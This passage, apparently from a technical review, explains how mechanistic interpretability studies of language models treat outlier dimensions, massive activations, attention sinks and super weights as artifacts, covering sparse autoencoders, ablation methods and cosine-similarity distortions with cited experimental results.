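# How interpretability methods decide which signals to discard as artifacts

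## What gets filtered out, and at which stage

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output. Researchers study activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes along the way. A large language model produces thousands of them per word at every layer, and researchers rarely analyse them all. They drop the first token of each text, shrink a few coordinates with enormous values, discard units of their own tools that respond to nearly everything or to nothing, and set aside whatever the tools fail to reproduce. They usually call these signals "artifacts". Some later turned out to serve a function in the model. Others are also real but distort the analysis if they are kept. Telling these cases apart requires a basic understanding of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models,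 and of sparse autoencoders and ablation, the two tools behind most of the evidence.

### How a transformer carries information

A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each. That vector is the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe it as a shared communication channel: each component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its output back. The components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward or MLP blocks, which work on each token separately. In the notation of Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, block number i changes the stream H as follows:

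H_(i+1) = H_i + F_i(RMSNorm(H_i))

Each block only adds to the stream, so a large value from an early block stays there until a later block adds its opposite.

The normalization step, RMSNorm, rescales each token's vector h to a fixed length before it enters a block: RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖, where d is the number of coordinates. If one coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate vector is 1,000 and the others are all 1, normalization changes the large one to about 64 and each of the others to about 0.06. An outlier in one coordinate therefore changes the values the next block receives in every coordinate.

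At each position, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from the current token and every earlier one. A softmax forces the weights to sum to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token can attend only to itself. When every text starts with the same beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, the activations at that position are the same for every text.

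### Sparse autoencoders

Individual neurons rarely have a single meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, small network that re-expresses an activation vector x as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has an encoder and a decoder:

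f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder's output f(x) is a long list of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a latent, and each latent has a column of W_dec, the direction it adds to the reconstruction x̂ when active. Each latent is meant to capture one feature, a property that the model itself represents. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 latents. One responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active.

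Training minimizes a loss with two terms, reconstruction error and a penalty S for using too many latents:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f(x))

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) commonly enforce sparsity in one of three ways. The original design uses an L1 penalty, where S is the sum of all latent activations and σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. TopK SAEs drop the penalty, keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, set values below it to zero and leave values above it unchanged. Their S is the number of active latents (the L0 penalty). *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses JumpReLU for the dictionaries that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. The L1 penalty grows with the size of each activation, whereas TopK and JumpReLU restrict only how many latents are active.

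Researchers interpret a latent by looking at the texts that activate it. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated version, in which a language model receives texts that strongly activate the latent and texts that don't, then names the concept that the first group shares. The procedure suits latents that respond to something narrow. When a latent is active on a third of all tokens, the texts give the language model little evidence of a specific concept, which is one reason researchers are suspicious of such latents.

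The standard score for a dictionary is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and E is the average over tokens. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and always predicting x̄ scores 1. Both sums run over all directions in the activation space, so each direction counts in proportion to its variance. Suppose 99% of the variance lies along one direction, and an SAE reconstructs that direction exactly but misses half of the remaining variance. Its FVU is 0.005, so a paper can truthfully report that the SAE explains 99.5% of the variance.

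### Ablation

FVU measures how closely a reconstruction matches the activations, not whether the model uses them. To test whether the model uses a signal, researchers ablate it, which means removing it during a run and observing what happens to the output. A network can't run with a value missing, so they have to put something in the signal's place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) defines the usual options for a component whose value on input x is A(x). Zero ablation inserts 0. Mean ablation inserts the average of A over many inputs. Resample ablation inserts A(x′), the value from another input drawn at random.

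Mean ablation and zero ablation are different experiments. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across inputs and preserve whatever is constant. Several of the signals that researchers discard are nearly constant, so mean ablation leaves them almost unchanged, while zero ablation removes them entirely. One laboratory can therefore correctly report that ablating an outlier is harmless, and another that the model fails without it.

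Zero ablation has a weakness, since zero is an arbitrary value that the component may never take in normal operation. Li and Janson distinguish damage from deletion, which removes information about the input, from damage from spoofing, which gives later layers false information. To isolate deletion, they replaced a component's value with the constant that did the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, the damage under the best constant was 11% of that under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. On this account, most of the importance that the standard methods measured was due to spoofing.

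Researchers have not agreed on one ablation method. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) favours resampling as probably the most principled, because it inserts only values the network really produces, including outliers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation but notes that a stricter test would check whether a supposedly irrelevant part can take any value from the training distribution without affecting the result.

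How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the question. When Li and Subramani ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks important for a task, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, tested both removing and keeping components in a model with the GPT-2 small architecture. Removing the components behind a prediction changed it in 81%, 74% and 75% of cases under zero, mean and resample ablation. Keeping only those components and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33%, 5% and 3% of cases. Zeroing the rest also deletes the many components that make the predicted token less likely, and Oskin attributes the inflated 33% to that. Calling a signal noise means claiming that the rest of the model suffices without it, and the replacement value matters most when testing that kind of claim.

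### What an exclusion acts on, and when

Residual stream activations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts this into a second table with the same rows and one column per latent. Methods exclude coordinates, token positions (image patches in vision models) or latents. Reconstruction error, the difference between an activation vector and the SAE's reconstruction of it, is a separate category that an analysis can keep as its own term or drop.

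Routine preprocessing can filter out coordinates, which makes the filtering easy to overlook. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) feeds its SAEs (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are written as vectors, which implies a separate mean and standard deviation for each coordinate. A coordinate that varies a thousand times as much as its neighbours then enters the SAE at the same scale as them. McDougall and colleagues instead divide whole vectors by a single number, so the outlier keeps its scale relative to the other coordinates.

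Signals can be discarded as early as the collection of activations. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) omits the first position of every sequence, so 2,048 tokens yield 2,047 vectors. In some models, omitting that one vector has a large effect. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of variance along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction in which activations vary most. Leaving out the first position cut that share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B it remained at 99.7%, because the extreme values there are not confined to the first token.

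The training loss can also filter out signals. McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on latents that are active too often, and when set aggressively, it eliminates every latent with a frequency above 10%. Because the penalty changes only the dictionary, not the language model, any signal those latents would have carried must go into other latents or the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues addressed the opposite problem by periodically resetting latents that had stopped activating.

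After training a dictionary, researchers often rank its latents by how much the model's loss rises when they set each one to zero, then study only the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan offer a version of this ranking that requires no retraining and leaves out latents aligned with PC1.

Evaluation metrics also exclude some data. *Gemma Scope 2* computes its scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens after masking the padding, start-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens, so poor reconstruction of the start token would not change a dictionary's published FVU.

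The last filter comes at the display stage. Bricken and colleagues plot the output words that a latent makes more or less likely, but leave out vocabulary items that are extremely rare or never used. This affects only what a person browsing the latents will notice.

A late filter is easier to undo than an early one. Anyone who has the language model and the dictionary can recompute a ranking or a score with the discarded items included. But recovering a latent that the training loss suppressed requires training a new dictionary, because the existing one doesn't contain it.

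### Three meanings of "artifact"

The literature applies one word to three situations that call for different treatment, and the conclusion sorts the cases by them.

In the strictest sense, an artifact is something the analysis method produces that has no counterpart in the model. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations from different random starting points, or seeds, and compared the 50 most important latents of each run with the latents of another. On average, 47 of the 50 had no match. They call these latents "seed artifacts" because only the seed had changed between runs. The same comparison can also suggest that a signal is not an artifact. In a comment published with *Towards Monosemanticity*, the researcher Neel Nanda reports a large cluster of latents that were almost never active and nearly all shared one encoder direction. That direction reappeared across seeds,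 which Nanda took as a sign that it belongs to the model, though the attempt to interpret it failed.

Another check is to remove the suspected source and train again. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) did this for latents active on more than a tenth of tokens. They took the activations of Gemma 2 2B, removed the directions these latents span, and trained a new SAE on what was left. Far fewer such latents formed. If the training procedure alone had been producing them, they should have come back.

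In a looser sense, an artifact is a real activation that exists only because of an incidental design choice in the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues use the word this way in their work on massive activations (extreme values in a few coordinates at a few tokens) and attention sinks (tokens that draw heavy attention whatever their meaning). They call the joint appearance of the two largely an architectural artifact, because design changes can suppress either one without degrading language modelling. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, tested one explanation of this kind, that the outliers arise because a single residual stream has to serve as both scratchpad and answer. Vemula gave small models a separate, protected channel for the answer, and the outlier reappeared inside it. This counts against that explanation but leaves open other incidental causes,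 such as the placement of normalization. The debate is about whether transformers in general need these activations, whereas interpretability researchers study existing models, which may depend on them even if a model trained under a different design would not.

In the remaining sense, a signal is an artifact if it is so large that it swamps the measurement of everything else, whether or not it is real or useful. The Qwen-2.5-7B dictionaries of Delisle and Tan explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations but leave 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1) unexplained. Removing PC1 before computing the score measures the dictionary more accurately, although PC1 is a genuine property of the model. PC1 also accounts for the unmatched latents in the seed comparison, because each training run rebuilds it from a different set of latents, most of which are artifacts in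 the strict sense.

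## Outlier dimensions in language models

In most transformer language models, a few of the residual stream's coordinates hold values far larger than the others on almost every input. Researchers found in 2021 that deleting these outlier dimensions badly damages the model, and that leaving them in makes a standard measure of similarity between activations nearly useless. Both effects also appear in later models, with exceptions.

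### The damage from deleting two coordinates

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words. BERT applies LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm, after each block rather than before it, so LayerNorm's output is the residual stream itself. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The paper looked for coordinates whose scaling factor and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the layer's average in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion.

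Disabling a coordinate means setting its scaling factor and bias to zero in all 12 layers. Disabling both coordinates changes 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters, or about 0.00004%, but it raised the model's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53. Disabling two random coordinates raised the loss only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, the loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

The team also fine-tuned BERT (trained it further) on a benchmark of language-understanding tasks, then disabled the two coordinates again. The score for rating how similar two sentences are fell by 44 points, and the score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell by 28. Disabling random pairs of coordinates changed no score by more than 1.1 points.

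Disabling the two outlier coordinates does more harm than their size alone explains, because they sit in the same position in layer after layer. Zeroing the 24 largest biases anywhere in the model, together with their scaling factors, raised the loss to only 3.42, compared with 4.53 for the outlier coordinates. The finished model depends on these coordinates, but it can learn the tasks without them if it is trained further. When the team disabled them before fine-tuning instead of after, BERT ended only 0.7 to 2.9 points below its normal scores.

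All of these tests are zero ablations, so they can't show whether BERT depends on how the coordinate varies between tokens or only on its usual size.

### Why they dominate cosine similarity

Researchers often compare two activation vectors u and v by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A single large coordinate can make two otherwise unrelated vectors look alike when they are compared by cosine similarity. For example, two vectors with 768 coordinates might both have the value 60 in the same coordinate, while their other 767 coordinates are of unit size and uncorrelated. The shared coordinate adds 60 × 60 = 3,600 to the dot product, and the products of the others roughly cancel. The squared length of each vector is 3,600 + 767 = 4,367, so the cosine is about 3,600/4,367 = 0.82. Without the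 shared coordinate, it would be about 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found real models more extreme than this. They measured the cosine similarity between random pairs of tokens and calculated how much each coordinate contributed to it. In layer 11 of XLNet, a 2019 language model, the average similarity was 0.98, and one coordinate contributed 99.6% of it. In the last layer of GPT-2, the average was 0.89, and one coordinate contributed 76%. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

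A high average would do little harm if the coordinate added the same amount to every pair, because the ranking of the pairs would stay the same. To test whether it did, they also recomputed the cosines without the top coordinate and measured how much of the original variation the new values explained. The new values explained only 5% in layer 11 of BERT and 3% in the last layer of XLNet, so a single coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens counted as similar.

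Two obvious repairs are deleting the coordinate and standardizing it. Standardizing subtracts the coordinate's mean over many tokens and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose the large coordinate averages 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A token with a value of 65 then gets +1, and a token with a value of 55 gets −1. The coordinate now counts as much as any other, and it keeps the difference between the two tokens, which deletion would remove.

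Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation is enough only when the coordinate varies little. If the coordinate has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 5, two tokens with the value 65 are both left with 5 after the subtraction, which adds 25 to their dot product and gives a cosine of about 0.03. If the standard deviation is 30, two tokens with the value 90 are both left with 30, and their cosine is 900/(900 + 767) = 0.54. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean didn't help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates have exceptionally high variance.

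Standardization worked best of the methods they tried. They compared cosines with human ratings of word similarity from four datasets, and standardizing improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT, even though it shrinks a real signal. After standardization, the later layers matched the human ratings as well as the middle ones or better, which contradicts other researchers' earlier conclusion, also based on cosine, that the last layers of these models represent word meaning poorly.

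The problem persists in some newer models. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) tested 19 models that turn sentences into vectors, with up to seven billion parameters, and measured what share of the total variance the most variable coordinate holds. The share was above 1% in nine of them. On those nine, the best alternative measure beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in rank correlation with human labels. Most of these alternatives compare the order of the coordinates or their absolute differences, so one huge value can't dominate the result. On the other ten models, the gain was 0.001. Those ten include most of the models trained specifically for comparing texts, so cosine is a reasonable default for such models, but a poor one for the raw activations of a general language model such as Qwen2.5-7B, where the gain was 0.067.

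### Whether the model relies on the same coordinates

*All Bark and No Bite* also claims that the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity don't dominate the model's behaviour. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant coordinate barely changed them. Kovaleva and colleagues, however, had found that disabling two coordinates in XLNet raised its loss from 5.2 to 8.4.

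The two results are compatible because the experiments differ. Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one layer at a time, and only in the last four layers. Kovaleva's team disabled coordinates in every layer at once. When they restricted the intervention to BERT's last layer, they too saw little harm, and the loss rose as they included more of the earlier layers. This makes sense because no later block uses the last layer's values, so changing them can affect little besides the output. The 2021 evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either paper's title: removing these coordinates throughout the network harms the model, but in some models removing them only near the end does little harm.

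In BERT, at least, both findings concern the same coordinates. Kovaleva's team noted that the activation vectors spread out fairly evenly after they disabled coordinates 308 and 381, so the coordinates BERT relies on are also the likely source of its inflated cosines. Researchers have good reason to shrink these coordinates when comparing activations, but they should expect the model to break if they shrink them in a running model or feed it a reconstruction that lacks them.

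### Links to token frequency

*Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) repeated the BERT experiment with five fine-tuning runs and confirmed the result. Disabling the outliers reduced accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another from 84.5% to 58.4%. It also made BERT predict common words more often and rare words less often. In both outlier coordinates, activation size correlated with the token's frequency in the training text far more strongly than in random coordinates.

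A coordinate's correlation with frequency is not always strongest in the layers where removing it does the most damage. The two coincide for coordinate 381, whose correlation peaks in layers 4 to 6. Coordinate 308 correlates most strongly with frequency in the early layers, but removing it harms masked-word prediction most in layers near the end.

To test for a causal link, Puccetti's team trained three smaller BERT models from the same starting point on different versions of the text. The first version had a separator token after every sentence, and disabling the model's worst outlier cut accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second had about a tenth as many separators, and disabling the model's single outlier cut accuracy further, from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, the team flattened the word distribution by replacing many occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Disabling that model's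 worst outlier only reduced accuracy from 76.8% to 74.4%.

The main evidence that skewed word frequencies produce outliers comes from the third model. That model was also worse to begin with, and the team acknowledged that its lower quality might explain part of the effect. The second model fits the hypothesis badly, because removing most copies of a very frequent token made the outlier matter more. The team suggested that a model with only one outlier may depend on it more.

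Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, examined the last layer of eight larger models that predict the next word. They called a coordinate an outlier if its median absolute value over 50,000 text fragments was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outliers among several thousand coordinates. The team then set either the outliers or all the other coordinates to zero. The table shows the percentage of next tokens each model predicted correctly and the number of different tokens it predicted.

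| Model | Outliers | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy, outliers zeroed | Accuracy, only outliers kept | Different tokens, intact | Different tokens, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 | 7,504 | 11,116 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 | 6,334 | 7,098 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 | 8,034 | 12,030 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 | 8,317 | 13,320 |
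| Qwen2.5-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 | 8,171 | 11,233 |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 | 7,911 | 9,026 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 | 8,229 | 8,539 |
| StableLM-2-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 8,029 | 1,821 |

Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. In the first five models, the outliers push the prediction towards very common tokens. Pythia-12B predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 fragments when only its 36 outliers were left.

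To score a candidate token, the model multiplies each coordinate of the last layer by a weight specific to that token and adds up the products. Common tokens tend to have large weights in the outlier coordinates. When Pythia-12B predicts a token that its outliers favour, the 36 outlier coordinates contribute about as much to the score as the other 5,084 together. When it correctly predicts "States", the outliers still raise the score of "the" just as strongly, but the other coordinates outweigh them. Macocco and colleagues conclude that the outliers act like a constant bonus for common words, which the rest of the model has to overcome when a rarer word fits better.

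A nearly constant signal of this kind is safe to drop when studying why the model treats two texts differently, because it explains little of the difference, but not when studying why the model predicts "the", because it is part of the reason.

The remaining three models don't follow this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-2-9B, the outliers contribute almost nothing to the scores of the tokens they supposedly favour, and removing them is nearly harmless. StableLM-2-12B loses 19 points of accuracy, but its predictions become less varied rather than more. A large coordinate in the last layer therefore doesn't necessarily serve this function, or any function that the model's accuracy depends on.

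The effect is also the opposite of the one in BERT, where removing outliers led to more common words. Macocco's team attributes the discrepancy to differences in model type and in the definition of an outlier. The choice of layers probably matters too, since Puccetti's team disabled coordinates in every layer, whereas most of the last-layer outliers in the newer models aren't outliers in earlier layers. The two papers may well describe different mechanisms, even though both use the term "outlier".

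### A role in normalization

Outliers that persist through the middle of the network need another explanation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen team, reports such outlier dimensions in four large open models: Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-Next, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3. These dimensions can occur without prominent massive activations, the extreme values at single tokens, as they do in GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next.

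They hypothesize that an outlier dimension controls the scale of the other dimensions, because one huge coordinate makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. The model can then discard the outlier itself, because RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Qiu's team found that these weights are far smaller for outlier dimensions, for example 0.006 where the average is 1. In the earlier example, normalization left an outlier of about 64 among values that had shrunk from 1 to 0.06. A learned weight of 0.006 would cut that outlier to 0.38, less than 1% of the vector's squared length, while the ordinary coordinates would reach the next block at a sixteenth of their usual size.

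This also suggests why standardizing is a sensible fix. The outlier is larger in the raw activations than in the input the next block receives. The learned weight reduces it, and dividing by the standard deviation also reduces it.

The team tested the hypothesis by training two-billion-parameter models under various restrictions. Training failed when they capped all residual stream values at 100. Adding a gate to the attention heads reduces the token-level extremes, and a model with this gate trained successfully even with a cap of 10. Its loss was 0.003 higher than without the cap. Much of the harm from capping the standard model therefore came from limiting those extremes. Replacing the normalization layers with a function that treats each coordinate separately nearly eliminated the outliers but raised the standard model's loss by 0.259.

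The team also gave the model another way to rescale activations, by inserting a small learned gate after each normalization layer. The largest activation dropped from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell by 0.006. Transformers apparently need this rescaling, and in the standard design they use outliers to do it. In that sense outliers are artifacts of the architecture, though existing models still depend on them.

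### The super weight

Some of the most extreme activations trace back to a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one such weight to zero in Llama-7B, a Meta model with about seven billion weights. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks fell from 70% to 35%, and the model produced gibberish. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.7 to 1,211. Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights, some larger than this one, left accuracy at 69% and perplexity at 6.1.

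The parameter sits in an early MLP block. Such a block expands a token's vector into a wider intermediate vector x and then maps it back to the residual stream with a matrix W, the down-projection. Coordinate j of the output is

y_j = Σ_k W_jk · x_k

If one x_k and the matching W_jk are both unusually large, their product dominates the sum and makes coordinate j of the output huge. To find the parameter quickly, Yu's team ran one prompt through the model and looked for a layer with a spike in both the input and the output of the down-projection. The positions of the input and output spikes give k and j. They zeroed that weight and repeated the search until the spikes had mostly disappeared. Most models had no more than three super weights, and the maximum was six. All four in OLMo-7B affect the same output coordinate, number 269.

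Zeroing the super weight in Llama-7B shrank the activation it produces, a massive activation at a fixed token position, by 75%. Restoring that activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. More than half of the damage must therefore have another cause, possibly the loss of the smaller values that the same weight writes at other tokens. Removing the weight also made common words more likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. Without the super weight, its top choice was "the", at 9%. The effect goes in the same direction in BERT, but in the opposite direction when the last-layer outliers of Pythia or Llama-3 are removed.

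The central result has held up. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose sharply in all of them, from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B. They also ran 1,000 text samples through OLMo-1B and found nine positions that produced the largest spikes in every sample.

The same paper concludes that not all language models have super weights, because zeroing weights in five further models had no effect. That conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the team zeroed the largest weights in those models instead of searching for activation spikes, and Yu's experiment had already shown that thousands of large weights are dispensable. The result confirms that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance, but the five models may still have super weights among those the team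 didn't zero.

Better evidence of exceptions comes from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel MLP blocks, called experts. In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) applied the spike search to four of these models. All four had candidate super weights, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped producing coherent text when Wesel zeroed them. Some spikes appeared only with the demonstration prompt from the original paper and vanished in an average over 100 varied prompts, so a single prompt can produce false candidates. The three critical weights in Qwen3-MoE lie in experts already identified in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, which reports that open models of this type commonly have a very small group of experts that play a pivotal role in the computation. A model can therefore depend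 heavily on a few experts even when no single weight is critical.

Even a true super weight can be replaced. *Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, reproduced the collapse that removing a super weight causes in OLMo-1B, then trained a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance without relearning the original value.

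## Attention sinks and the first token

Outlier dimensions are extreme for nearly every token, but massive activations occur at only a few tokens, almost always including the first. The first token is usually also an attention sink, a token that receives far more attention than its meaning justifies. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the attention heads of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B direct almost 80% of their attention to the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in a typical prompt.

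They measured sinks with a formula from *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024):

sink rate = (1/LH) · Σ_(l,h) 1[(1/T) · Σ_t α_t1 > ε]

The formula gives the share of heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds a threshold ε. L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, T is the number of tokens, and α_t1 is the weight that token t gives to the first token in a particular head. With ε at 0.8, the share was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the largest.

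Researchers described the pattern in 2019 under the names "null attention" and "no-op". The term "attention sink" comes from 2023 work on streaming models, which read long texts through a moving window. Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, recounts that these models' performance dropped abruptly once the first tokens left the window.

### Why analysts leave out the first token

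Researchers also exclude the first token in work other than training and scoring sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) collected latent activations over 10 million tokens and filtered out those at BOS tokens before giving a language model examples to explain. They don't state a reason. Cancedda removed the first token from a plot of attention weights "for readability".

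The main problem in SAE training is that squared error gives long vectors too much weight. If the first token's vector has length 1,000 and every other vector has length 20, the squared lengths are 1,000,000 and 400, so the first token outweighs the other 2,047 tokens of a 2,048-token text combined. The SAE then uses capacity on a vector that hardly changes from text to text.

In automated explanation, the top examples for a latent that responds strongly to the BOS token would all show that token.

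The first token can also distort probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations to detect a property of a text. If the probe's input is an average over all tokens, an activation of 1,000 at the first token adds 10 to the average in a 100-token text and 100 in a 10-token text. The probe could then detect the text's length instead of the property.

When the first token receives 80% of the attention weight, the other tokens share the remaining 20%, so their columns in an attention plot look almost uniformly dark.

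### How a massive activation forms and disappears

Sun and colleagues traced massive activations through the Llama and Qwen families. They count attention and feed-forward blocks separately, so a 32-layer model has 64 blocks, and the even-numbered ones are feed-forward.

The activations come from one or two early feed-forward blocks. In these models, such a block computes

F(h) = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ (W_up h))

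where h is the normalized input and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is close to x for large positive x and close to zero for large negative x. If SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged, each entry of the intermediate vector is a product of two linear functions of h. Every output coordinate k is then a quadratic function of the input:

y_k ≈ hᵀ S_k h

The matrix S_k depends only on the block's weights. In the few coordinates that develop massive activations, S_k has one eigenvalue λ_k far larger than all the others, and the formula reduces to

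y_k ≈ λ_k (s · h)²

where s is the corresponding eigenvector, scaled to length one. Since normalization fixes the length of h at √d, the output equals λ_k · d · cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the input and s. An input with a cosine of 0.8 therefore gets an output 1,600 times as large as an input with a cosine of 0.02.

Sun and colleagues call this a directional quadratic amplifier. The affected coordinates share nearly the same s, so they spike together, and the λ_k determine the almost fixed ratios between their values. In Llama 3 8B, these coordinates are 788, 1384 and 4062.

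The first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Its attention weights are always 1, so each attention block multiplies its vector by the same fixed matrix in every text, and these matrices turn the vector towards s. Which token comes first hardly matters, since 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items in Llama 2 7B produced massive activations when the team placed them in the first position, and the share was above 98% in all seven models tested. Most exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Periods and line breaks later in a text can align with s in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

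After a block writes the extreme values, the residual stream carries them forward. The blocks that follow typically add values a hundred to a thousand times smaller to those coordinates. Near the end, one or more blocks cancel the extreme values by writing values of about the same size with the opposite sign.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that write the extreme values | Blocks that cancel them |
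|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

In Llama 2, the extreme values appear at block 4 in the 7B model and block 8 in the 13B model. Cancedda had already used a different method to trace them to the same two feed-forward blocks, in the second and fourth layers. In the 13B model, the last layers erase the large vector at the BOS token, then replace it with one that encodes which words are likely to start a text.

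Between the early and late blocks, normalization turns massive activations into attention sinks. RMSNorm shrinks the first token's ordinary coordinates to nearly zero, leaving only the few extreme ones. Because the ratios between these extreme coordinates are fixed, two tokens with massive activations look nearly identical after normalization, even if they had little in common before. Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between such tokens approaches 1 after the early block.

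Each attention head multiplies a token's normalized vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The weight that a token gives to an earlier one depends on the dot product of its query with the earlier token's key, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values. Since the sink's normalized vector has only a few non-zero coordinates, its key is almost constant and usually lies in a subspace of one or two dimensions, whereas a Llama head has 128. In some heads, most queries are closer in direction to this key than to the keys of ordinary tokens, and those heads develop a sink. The key's direction matters more than its length. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports that the first token's keys are much shorter than other keys but form a smaller angle with the queries.

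### One layer, one coordinate or a direction

Two papers from later in 2026 give narrower accounts of the origin. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace it to a single layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. There, the learned weights of RMSNorm enlarge the first token far more than the others, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it further. They consider the feed-forward block the main driver and RMSNorm a regulator of its scale.

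The role they give RMSNorm is consistent with the amplifier account, because Sun and colleagues fold RMSNorm's learned weights into the matrices that follow, so the same effect appears in their formulas as part of the feed-forward weights. The single-layer claim is harder to defend, because Qwen2.5 7B has two blocks that write extreme values, and Cancedda found that Llama 2 70B builds its sink vector in two steps, in its third and ninth layers.

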